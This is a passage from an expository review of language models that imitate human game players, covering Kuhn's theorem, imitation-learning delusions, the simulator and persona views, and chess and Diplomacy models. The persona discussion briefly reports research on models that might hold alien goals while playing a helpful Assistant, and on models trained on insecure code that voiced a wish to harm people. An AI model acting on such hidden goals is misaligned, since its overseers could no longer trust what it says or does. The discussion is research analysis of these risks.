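The numbers from the prisoner's dilemma show the cancellation. Against an opponent who defects in round one, the clone cooperates in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.68 × 0.301 = 0.205. A person drawn at random from the population does so with probability 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95, which is also 0.205. So the clone could start each game without a fixed type and still produce games indistinguishable from the population's. Kang and colleagues describe the equivalent in dialogue, where a prompt that gives a few traits fits many people, so two runs may continue as different people without either being an error.

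The theorem also implies that transcripts under one prompt cannot show that a model contains several strategists. A single player who deliberately cooperated with 30 percent probability after one history and 8 percent after another would leave the same records as the three types together. Evidence for several strategists has to come from changing the prompt or the training text, or from examining the model's internals.

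### Play that nobody in the population shows

A language model's only record of the game is the text in its context, so it lacks perfect recall if that text omits any of its own moves. Suppose the opponent defects in round one, and the prompt for round two lists only that move. The clone then cooperates with the population's average probability of 23 percent, whatever it did in round one. It cooperates in both rounds in 0.68 × 0.23 = 15.6 percent of games instead of 20.5 percent, even though its cooperation rate in each round still matches the human average.

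The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a one-player example of this failure. The player moves twice and forgets the first move before making the second. If the player draws a complete plan at random at the start, the two moves can always match, with both matching pairs possible. No behavior strategy can do this, because the second choice cannot depend on the first.

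Experimenters create the same situation when they put each question to a model in a new conversation. For example, a population might consist of three equally common types of people, each of which defects in a different one of three games and cooperates in the other two. Two thirds of the population would then cooperate in any given game, so a clone at temperature zero would cooperate in all three, which none of these people would do. At temperature 1, only 44 percent of the clone's sets of answers would contain exactly one defection, as every person's does.

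A researcher who averages runs can create a player who isn't in the mixture, even after recording each run correctly. If half of the runs in the guessing game give 0 and half give 33, the average is 16.5, which is a plausible guess for a thoughtful reader of *Spektrum* but one that neither type in the mixture would make.

### Why the clone need not respond well to its opponent

Because the training penalty doesn't include the game's payoffs, the clone's moves need not be good responses to any opponent. For example, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating 68 percent of the time is not a best response to any belief about the opponent.

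In the repeated game, the clone also fails to exploit simple opponents. Against an opponent who always cooperates, it cooperates in 68 percent of rounds. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone), it averages 3.64 points per round, while constant defection would earn 5. Against a constant defector, it cooperates in 23 percent of rounds after the first and earns nothing in them. A hundred more rounds would not improve these averages, because the history changes which type of player the clone imitates, and none of the three types learns to beat an opponent.

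Players who used different rules may each have correctly anticipated their opponents. Always defecting is a best response to an opponent who always defects, and tit-for-tat is a best response to another tit-for-tat player if neither makes a mistake and the game is likely enough to continue. A clone that mixes both rules will sometimes play each one against the wrong opponent.

Telling the model in the prompt that the player won can fail as a remedy, and *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a small card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses.

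Suppose that a model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of all games open with a heart and win, while an eighth open with a diamond and win, all by playing three diamonds. A model that correctly predicts how winners play therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time. It would do better to open with a diamond, because it would then play two more diamonds and win. But its first move reflects how players in the data fared after opening with a diamond, and most of them lost. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

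In this game, the model wins two thirds of the time, compared with three eighths for the random players, but optimal play would always win. Each round of retraining the model on its own winning games would double the odds of an opening diamond, raising its probability from one third to one half, then to two thirds and four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to optimal play in the limit. This is one way post-training could turn a clone of mediocre players into a good player without new human examples.

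### When a model's own moves mislead it

In the prisoner's dilemma, the clone's first move changed its probabilities for the second as though the move were evidence about who was playing. Kuhn's theorem shows that this is harmless here, even though the first move was only a random draw. A type consists only of a way of playing, so the clone cannot be wrong about which type it is. If its probabilities ignored its own moves, each round would amount to drawing a new person from the population, and the games would no longer look like any one player's.

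The situation changes if the demonstrators knew something about the world that the transcripts leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. It correctly learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize.

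When the model plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half. An expert's choice of box 1 is evidence that the prize is in box 1, but a random draw by the model is not. To correct the error, the calculation has to treat the model's choice as an intervention, an act that came from outside the process that produced the data. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next, the two calculations are:

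- action as evidence: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

With the intervention, the model can learn from what its action caused but not from the fact that it acted.

The error can grow over repeated rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which one is best chooses it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. When a clone treats its own choices as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies its odds that the machine is the best one by 6. If the machine then fails to pay, the odds should fall to a third, but the combined effect is to double them, so the clone becomes more confident in a machine that just lost. In two of the three published runs, such a clone mostly keeps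 choosing a bad machine through all twenty rounds. In the three runs where the clone treats its choices as interventions, it mostly chooses the best machine by the end.

The same can happen in a social game. Suppose pairs of players talked before a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the transcripts omit the conversation. Players who expected cooperation after the talk cooperated, the rest defected, and their expectations were usually correct. A clone that opens with cooperation by chance will then overestimate the probability that its opponent cooperates too, although the two never talked. The error could also arise without unrecorded conversations, if cooperative people in the corpus came from groups that mostly played among themselves.

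Ortega and colleagues and Douglas and colleagues both conclude that larger models and more transcripts of the same kind would not remove the problem, because it does not come from poor prediction. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) still treats the gap between the demonstrators' data and the imitator's own play as the central difficulty when demonstrators had hidden information. The gap is small when observations soon reveal that information. Ortega and colleagues' solution requires an expert who can say what they would do in the situations the model's own actions lead to, which a fixed set of transcripts can't provide. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining the model on its own actions and their results also eliminates the delusion, without an expert.

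A correction that ignores the model's own moves would fix the slot-machine clone but would spoil the copy of the prisoner's dilemma population. Choosing correctly between the two corrections requires knowing why the demonstrators acted as they did, but the transcripts may fit several explanations.

### Limited data, imperfect fit and unfamiliar histories

Real models learn from a finite amount of text. Foster and colleagues bound the resulting error when the demonstrator's true rule is among the candidates the learner can represent. Their bound implies, for example, that with a million candidate rules and 10,000 independent transcripts, the clone's probability for any event in a game is within about 6 percentage points of the true one, with 95 percent confidence. The length of the game doesn't appear in this bound.

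However, a guarantee about the whole population allows large errors about small groups. The clone could misrepresent every player of a type that makes up 1 percent of the transcripts and still stay well within 6 points. A prompt that singles out that type would expose the error. The bound also applies only when the opponents are the same as in the transcripts. If an experimenter's program alternates between cooperation and defection for a hundred rounds, and nobody in the corpus faced such an opponent, the training penalty did not directly constrain how the model responds.

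If no candidate matches the population exactly, the length of the game matters. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the learner with the best candidate. They find that next-token prediction can multiply that candidate's error by a factor that grows with sequence length, and that for any objective of this type the factor must grow at least in proportion to length. A model could therefore copy the opening moves of a hundred-round game well and still drift away from every type in the population.

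Some drift may come from how a clone infers which type of author it is imitating. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of careful authors, who make a mistake in 1 percent of steps, and careless authors, who make one in 20 percent. A clone starts with an error rate of 10.5 percent. After one error, a careless author is 20 times as likely as a careful one, and the clone's error rate rises to about 19 percent.

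*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect in real language models that had to look up numbers and keep a running sum. The experimenters varied the number of errors in a model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at step 100. Accuracy fell as the number of earlier errors rose, by more than the length of the text alone would explain. Larger models were no less affected. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared in these experiments when the models used a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. The results fit the idea that a model's own moves act as evidence about the author, though a network that only copied patterns from its context could make the same errors.

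## The simulator view, its rivals and what each predicts

The idea that a model's own text is evidence about its author originated outside research on games. Between 2022 and 2026, several researchers proposed versions of it as a general account of what language models are. They disagree about whether a model imitates one author or a whole situation, and about how much of the account still holds after post-training.

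### Authors and characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. One third believe the statements in a set A, one third believe those in a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author and 36 percent only with an author who believes both sets.

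A network that had learned only the average author would have produced very different figures. If A and B are equally large and share no statements, it would have drawn each statement from either set with equal probability, and only about one article in 500 would have kept to a single set. The network could write as any of the three authors, but it contradicted itself from one article to the next, so Andreas concludes that it had no coherent beliefs as a whole.

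Andreas claims that real language models sometimes do the same. While predicting the next word, a model may approximately and partially infer the beliefs, desires and intentions behind the text, and these inferences then affect what it writes. Strategist types fit this description well, since a level-2 player has a belief about how others reason and a generous dictator has a desire about who gets the money. But real models are less reliable than the toy network. For example, a version of GPT-3 continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by describing a childhood in which the mother always made grilled cheese.

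Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra, terms they take from the pseudonymous writer janus. A character can seem to have goals, but the simulator that produces it has none. A user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has brought out a different character, not exposed the model's real self, because the model doesn't have one.

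Another of janus's ideas is that a model trained to predict can produce characters with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think this is basically right. If so, a model that can derive the equilibrium of the guessing game may still write 33 if the text so far suggests that a student is writing.

### Does the model commit to a character?

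Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor, who works out who the character is during the performance. Their example is twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A model in the first role answers without having picked an object, keeping each answer consistent with its earlier ones. Each answer rules out some of the remaining objects. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits, and if the guesser regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a classroom exercise and compares it to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's version of the game, in which the object emerges only from the questions.

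The same test works in a repeated game. An experimenter could ask a model to settle silently on a strategy, let it play five rounds of mutual cooperation, have the opponent defect in the sixth, and generate the model's next move many times. A tit-for-tat player would always retaliate. The model may retaliate in some runs and forgive in others, which would show that it had not committed to one fixed rule. This variation would not show that the model contains several characters, because by Kuhn's theorem a single player who randomizes at each move could produce the same behavior.

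A model can commit to a choice if it has somewhere to store it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it could record the object in notes hidden from the user, and the reasoning that many current models write before answering can serve this purpose. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that a network also carries forward more than the words of the transcript. For each earlier token, it stores internal results that later predictions can use. In Llama 3 70B, an open model far smaller than the largest ones, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, and each link carries 128 numbers.

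A strategy could in principle be among these stored results, but the network computes them from the text with practically no randomness, so every rerun from the same text would contain the same strategy. Two runs can diverge only if sampling draws different tokens.

### Predicting a whole situation

Hubinger and colleagues propose that a capable language model predicts the world as recorded by a camera, meaning the whole process that turns events into training text, including which pages end up online and which ones the developers keep. They find it implausible that the model simulates one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings, and a model that represented only authors would predict text badly. Given a prompt, the model would infer what state of the world would most probably have produced it. They expect the model to represent the author's immediate surroundings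 in detail and distant events only roughly.

For a game, this means that the hidden variable in the mixture formula has to cover the opponent, the experimenter and the document's purpose as well as the player's type. Suppose a prompt says that the player faces a grandmaster. This shows only that a text says so, not that there is a grandmaster. Such sentences occur in tournament reports, textbook problems and novels where the underdog wins. A model might play a reckless move because it fits the scene in a novel, although the same character would have played safely in a tournament report.

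The formula still holds if its hidden variable stands for a situation instead of a player. But its predictions become weaker, because there are far more situations than strategist types, and nearly any move suits some situation. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the document's apparent purpose fixed while changing the description of the player.

A different criticism is that predicting what someone writes can take more skill than writing it. A chess column may show a position from a finished game and then print the winning move. The columnist copied the move from the record, but a model that has never seen the game must find the move to predict it confidently. Training can therefore reward skill that the writer didn't need, and the model might acquire this skill without simulating anyone. Hubinger and colleagues list several other things that next-token training might produce,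 from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent with its own goals. We can't tell from the training objective alone which of them we have.

### The persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Beckmann and Butlin describe how attention has since moved to the single helpful character that chatbot users normally meet. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) name this newer view and defend it in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on the research blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

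A persona is a character with stable traits that a model can enact. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The view is therefore compatible with a mixture of strategists in the base model, and adds a claim about how post-training changes that mixture.

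In the strictest version, post-training works like Bayes' rule. Each training example raises the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others. This would explain why a model that learned to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, since people who used such names mostly lived in the 19th century.

Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. A model that only predicted what users write should not favor either side of the coin. Claude chose the side that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other side 1 percent of the time, while its base model typically gave each side about 50 percent.

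Explanations in terms of personas are also easy to produce after the fact. Models that learned to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people, which the persona selection model explains by the fact that malicious programmers write insecure code. But careless programmers write it too, so a model that stayed harmless might have seemed to fit just as well. The bird names are better evidence, because it is hard to think of many modern writers who use them. Researchers studying games should write down their predictions before looking at the moves.

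Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant's traits explain. The possibilities they consider range from a model that only computes what the Assistant would do to one that has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to achieve them. They also consider that another persona may be playing the Assistant, or that the Assistant may belong to a story whose plot affects what it does.

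The most important possibility for games is that post-training might create what Marks and colleagues call a router, a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. A model rewarded for winning might learn when to play like a banker and when to play like a monk. Each move would resemble some human's, but which human's would depend on the payoffs. Marks and colleagues expect the router to be crude and perhaps to fail in situations unlike those in training.

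### Four rival accounts

A model may instead have learned how often people in general make each move, without tracking who is playing. Such an averaged human responds to the rules and the opponent's earlier moves but not to its own. For example, after an opponent's first defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the averaged human would be equally likely to cooperate whatever it had played before, while a clone of the mixture would be more or less likely to cooperate depending on its own earlier moves.

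A post-trained model may also play every game as the same helpful and fair-minded assistant. This view is narrower than the persona selection model, in which the Assistant can also play other characters. When a prompt asks for a ruthless trader, the Assistant might play the trader faithfully or more kindly than the prompt asks. The narrower view doesn't cover base models.

A solver computes a good move from the payoffs. Reinforcement learning can create such players without human examples, as it did in chess and Go. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* argues that it is fairly easy to train and run a language model as an agent for a specific task instead of as a simulator. The essay describes these agents as evidential decision theorists, which treat their own choices as evidence about the world. Such an agent cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma because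 its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A solver can therefore depart from the Nash equilibrium, so a test for solvers has to specify their beliefs about their opponents.

Finally, a model may recognize a famous game and repeat the textbook answer. Marks and colleagues mention that chatbots give bizarre replies to altered versions of well-known riddles, and altered games could expose such recall. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If the 5 and the 0 both become 2, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. A model that reasons from the payoffs would then cooperate, while one that only recalls the textbook answer would still defect.

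### Six predictions

The table shows what each account predicts in its pure form, for a model that samples at temperature 1. Real models may combine features of several accounts.

| Test | Mixture of types | Averaged human | Stable assistant | Solver | Textbook recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | Vary as players do in such texts | Vary as the whole population does | Vary little | Vary only between equally good moves | Vary little in famous games |
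| Moves within one episode | Fit one type, so early moves predict later ones | Match the average in each round, whatever the model did before | Fit the same character in every episode | Fit the payoffs | Fit the standard solution |
| A named persona | Play shifts toward what such people do | No change | Tone changes more than moves | No change | No change, unless textbooks link the persona to an answer |
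| Unfamiliar labels, same payoffs | Changes about as much as people's play | Changes about as much as people's play | Little change, unless the labels raise a moral issue | No change | The standard answer disappears |
| A changed opponent | Reacts as the current type would, even if this loses | Reacts as people do on average | Applies the same values to everyone | Switches to the best response | No change |
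| After post-training | Fewer types, with new weights | Little change | The character takes over | Better play if training rewarded similar tasks | Little change |

Interpreting how a model responds to new move labels requires knowing how people respond to them. Suppose the moves are J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect". If people play the same way under both sets of labels, the mixture view predicts that the model will too, while a model that relies on recall may play differently because the words that prompted its answer are gone. If people cooperate more when they see the word "cooperate", a similar change in the model fits the mixture view. If only the model's play changes greatly, that suggests it relies on recall or cannot identify the type of player from an unusual format.

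Both the mixture view and the stable-assistant view can explain a fall in variety after post-training. Naming other personas in the prompt is a better test. If post-training only changed the mixture's starting weights, a strong enough description of a selfish player should still produce selfish play. A stable assistant would keep making fair offers, even while writing in a selfish player's voice.

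Fresh samples from the mixture and the averaged human look the same when the prompt contains no information about the player. To separate the mixture, averaged-human and solver views, an experimenter can pair the model with an opponent who is known to ignore past moves, then edit the record to change the model's own first move from "cooperate" to "defect". The mixture view predicts that this edit will change the model's later moves, while the other two predict that it will not.

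A network that only copies patterns from its context would also respond to the edit. To rule out copying, the experimenter can show the model a player's record in the prisoner's dilemma, which contains no division of money to copy, and then ask how the same player divides money in a dictator game. The mixture view predicts that a cooperative record will raise the amount given, to the extent that people who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also give more in the dictator game.

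### Inconsistencies that would count for or against the mixture

Inconsistent play alone is weak evidence for a mixture, since a model that moved at random would also be inconsistent. For the variation to support a mixture, separate runs should cluster near types that researchers specified in advance, and each run should mostly stay within its cluster. A new prompt should also change the sizes of the clusters in the direction researchers would predict from human data.

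A mixture's probability for a move is a weighted average of the probabilities under each type, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. Suppose every type on the list cooperates between 5 and 95 percent of the time after a certain history. If a model cooperates 99 percent of the time after that history, over enough runs to exclude chance, this mixture doesn't describe it, and researchers can't fix the mismatch by adding a highly cooperative fictional character to the list afterwards.

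The mixture view also fails if personas have the wrong effects. If "nurse", "plumber" and "hedge fund manager" all raise offers by the same amount, although people in those jobs make different offers, then the model is responding only to the presence of a persona. A model that picks whichever move the prompt lists first far more often than people do is also not imitating them in that respect.

Contradictions within a single run are harder to judge. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its hidden reasoning, began its answer by denying it, and took the denial back in the next line. They think the model was trying to combine two incompatible traits of the Assistant, a habit of answering "no" to such questions and a good knowledge of arithmetic. They attribute other strange mistakes to the model's limited abilities. Similarly, a novelist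 who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does.

This defense is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any failure. In a game, researchers can check it by asking the model separately what the payoffs are and what a tit-for-tat player would do next. If the model answers correctly but still makes a series of moves that would be unlikely for every type on the list, ignorance of the game doesn't explain those moves, and they count against the mixture.

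## Models trained on the game records of known players

The mixture view is easier to test when researchers know exactly whose moves a model has learned, as they can with chess. The free website Lichess publishes billions of games, and each record lists every move and both players' ratings. Ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, range from around 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals. A researcher can therefore train a model only on games by players of a chosen strength.

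### How a clone can outplay its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers on Lichess games from 2023, capping the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The models learned to predict the next character in a text of moves and results. They never received the rules, the board position or anyone's rating. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels.

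At a temperature near zero, the models with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, better than any player in their training data. At temperature 1, neither outperformed the players it was trained on, and the model with a cap of 1500 never did.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose that players find the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and spread their other choices evenly over nine worse moves. A perfect clone at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. At temperature 0 it always plays the best move, because each mistake has a probability of only about 7 percent. But if players make the same mistake the other 60 percent of the time, the clone at temperature 0 makes it every time and plays worse than they do.

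At temperature 1, the model is not expected to outperform the best player it was trained on. If each player is equally likely to have made the move, the model's expected result in any set of positions is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's.

Sampling at a low temperature helped mainly in a few positions. For the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, it raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake.

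Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model with a cap of 1500 failed to improve on its teachers because their errors were not diverse enough. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that this is less true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. The players' moves did vary less as the cap rose, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle game.

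A simpler possibility is that a network of this size, working without a board, cannot play much above a rating of 1500, whoever's games it is trained on. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, also trained a 50-million-parameter model, but on ordinary Lichess games. The players' average rating was about 1690, and the model did not reach that level.

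More recent models trained on strong players' games also improve little when the players are stronger. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters on a billion games between players rated 1800 or more. The model always played its most probable move and reached a rating of 1837 against a weakened Stockfish. Further training on games between players rated at least 2200 raised this by only 53 points, to 1890. These results are on Stockfish's scale and aren't directly comparable with Lichess ratings. Strong players calculate many moves ahead, and choosing the move they are most likely to play can't replace that calculation if the network fails to learn it.

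None of this shows that a clone has learned several kinds of player. The percentages in the ten-move example could come from identical players who each make random mistakes, or from three specialists who each play perfectly in a different third of all positions and pick at random in the rest. In both cases, the training data for any one position would look the same, and the clone would play perfectly at temperature zero.

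*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases using simulated writers who describe facts about a fictional world. When 100 writers each knew 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a small language model trained on their texts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the writers' own.

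Writers' errors are often not independent, because people share misconceptions. A model can still do better than any one writer if people write mostly about what they know. A question about law is more likely to appear in a text by a lawyer, so the model gives lawyers' answers more weight on that question, just as it gives cryptographers' answers more weight on questions about cryptography. Because the weights of the mixture depend on the context, the model can in principle beat every writer even at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues found high accuracy in this setting when there were enough writers and each kept closely to their own subject.

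### Inferring skill from the moves

If a chess model uses earlier moves to infer what kind of player it is imitating, its activations should contain information about the player's skill. Karvonen tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, using activations from turns 25 to 35. A probe on an untrained network of the same design reached 69.3 percent, so part of the accuracy came from the text of the game rather than anything the model had learned.

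A probe can find information that the model never uses. Karvonen therefore also averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and used the result as a "skill vector". Adding this vector to the activations should make the model play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table shows the 50-million-parameter model's score against the weakest level of Stockfish, with draws counting as half a win.

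| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the vector helped only slightly from the normal starting position, perhaps because the model already played about as well as it could. When games began with 20 random moves, the model's score fell sharply, and adding the vector restored a good part of it. The probe classified 99.4 percent of the games with random openings as games by weak players.

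Bayes' rule predicts this drop for a mixture of strong and weak players. Random moves are far more likely from weak players, so an accurate clone continues the game badly, just as the clone of careful and careless authors made more errors after its first one. Unfamiliar positions probably also explain some of the drop, but if they explained all of it, adding a skill vector from ordinary games would not have helped so much.

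### Choosing a player's rating

The Maia chess models, developed by a group that includes Ashton Anderson at the University of Toronto, predict the moves of human players at a given rating. The original 2020 Maia used a separate network for each rating range. Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The opponent's rating matters because a player's best move can depend on whom they expect to face, as in the centipede game.

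In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that the most recent version, Maia-3, correctly predicts 57.1 percent of human moves in fast games, compared with 51.6 percent for the original Maia and 52.0 percent for Maia-2 on the same positions. Unlike the earlier models, Maia-3 also takes the preceding positions as input. Monroe and colleagues argue that earlier moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Maia-3 also has a different design, so the history doesn't account for the whole gain.

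A model can predict individual moves well and still be an unrealistic player. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes move accuracy for ignoring how much people's choices vary. If 60 percent of players choose one move and 40 percent another, a model gets the highest accuracy by always predicting the more common one. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that Maia-1100, which learned from players rated around 1100, is rated about 1600 on human chess platforms. Always playing the most common move may explain the gap, because it would remove many individual mistakes.

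A model that picks the move most players would make should still make the mistakes that many of them share. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia's moves with those of the chess engine Leela and found that Maia showed most of the human biases examined, but not a reluctance to move pieces backwards.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside Maia-2 when the rating changes. They selected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at a low rating and plays the best move at a high one. They then trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's activations. The probes' average accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly changed with the rating, which indicates that the model still encoded threats when it imitated a novice who overlooked them.

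Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into moves. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14 to 83 percent. Even a final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating reached 80 percent when applied to activations from the lowest ratings. However, each retrained layer specialized in one concept and usually did worse than the original in positions that depended on other concepts, so the retraining did not uncover an all-round expert. The concepts also describe only the current board, not plans several moves deep.

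A weak move by a language model in an experiment doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge to make a better one. But Maia-2 receives the rating as a separate input to each of its two transformer blocks, and Jiao and colleagues don't claim that a language model told to act like a novice works the same way.

Individual players are harder to imitate than rating groups. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on one player's games improves the prediction of that player's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model often predicts the player better. A later method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games because it starts from players with similar styles whose games it has already learned. Twenty games can apparently be enough to match a player to a known style, but not to learn a new one.

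### Ratings in the header of a game record

A chess game in text form usually begins with a header that names the players and gives their ratings. A general language model trained on many such records could learn to use the header as Maia uses its rating input.

Some general models have clearly learned from these records. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) reports that OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could play chess although nobody had designed it for the game. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) gave this model a header with the players' ratings and the time limit. Its preferred move matched the human's in 55 percent of positions from fast games, compared with 50 percent for the original Maia and 52 percent for Maia-2, which were both built to predict human moves. GPT-3.5 had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves, which the two Maia models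 don't see.

A model can predict well without using the rating, so a direct test has to change the rating and keep the moves the same. *ChessGPT* (2023) ran this test on two general language models, LLaMA and RedPajama, and on a version of RedPajama trained further on chess text. The results were much the same at every rating, so the label had little effect on these models. They are old and fairly small, and the result may not hold for current ones.

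Written prompts steer a model's play much more effectively when it has been trained on labelled games. UniMaia, a chess network that Siu and Istead trained to follow written prompts, changes its move probabilities smoothly as the rating in the prompt rises. At ratings far below any in its training data, it drifts back towards stronger play. Small changes in wording can noticeably alter its moves. Badanin trained a model on written descriptions of playing styles, and a prompt asking for queenside castling raised the share of games with that move from 13 to 94 percent. Both models had millions of examples linking descriptions to play, which ordinary web text does not provide.

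Developers may also remove some players' games from the training data. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. A header with a rating of 1100 would then describe a player whose games the developers had left out. A famous name is also hard to interpret, because it suggests particular openings and published games as well as a level of skill.

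Later general models did not consistently improve on this ability. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the models tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average chess.com user, who is rated about 611. Siu and Istead note that newer GPT models often make illegal moves despite being generally more capable. Post-training or the prompt format may prevent a model from continuing a game record as it would in pretraining.

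### Diplomacy and human conventions

Unlike chess, where two players have opposite interests, the board game Diplomacy has seven players who compete for territory but need some cooperation to get far. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate human play from more than 150,000 games of a version in which players cannot talk to each other. The network beat the rule-based programs of the time. However, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that models trained to imitate people often play worse than those people, in chess and Go as well as in Diplomacy.

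A program that learns entirely from self-play, in which copies of it play each other and adjust to the results, may not do well against players that learned from human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, an agent trained this way that was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, a single DORA agent did no better than average against six agents trained on human data, though a single human-like agent lost badly against six DORA agents.

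The number of players explains much of this. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. With seven players it doesn't, and there can be many equilibria with different conventions about whom to support and when to attack. Driving on the left, for example, is an equilibrium if everyone does it, but it is dangerous where everyone else drives on the right. DORA had learned conventions that worked among copies of itself.

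Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with a search for better moves. Their method for Diplomacy, piKL, starts from a clone that gives each action a the probability τ(a). It then looks for new probabilities π(a) that earn a high expected payoff without moving far from the clone. If Q(a) is the payoff expected from action a, the method maximizes

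Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a)/τ(a)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clone, and λ sets the penalty for departing from human play. If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best probabilities are proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). The table gives an invented example with three possible actions.

| Action | Expected payoff | Clone | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ close to 0 |
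|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 60% | 55% | 16% | 0% |
| B | 0.4 | 39% | 44% | 78% | 0% |
| C | 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 100% |

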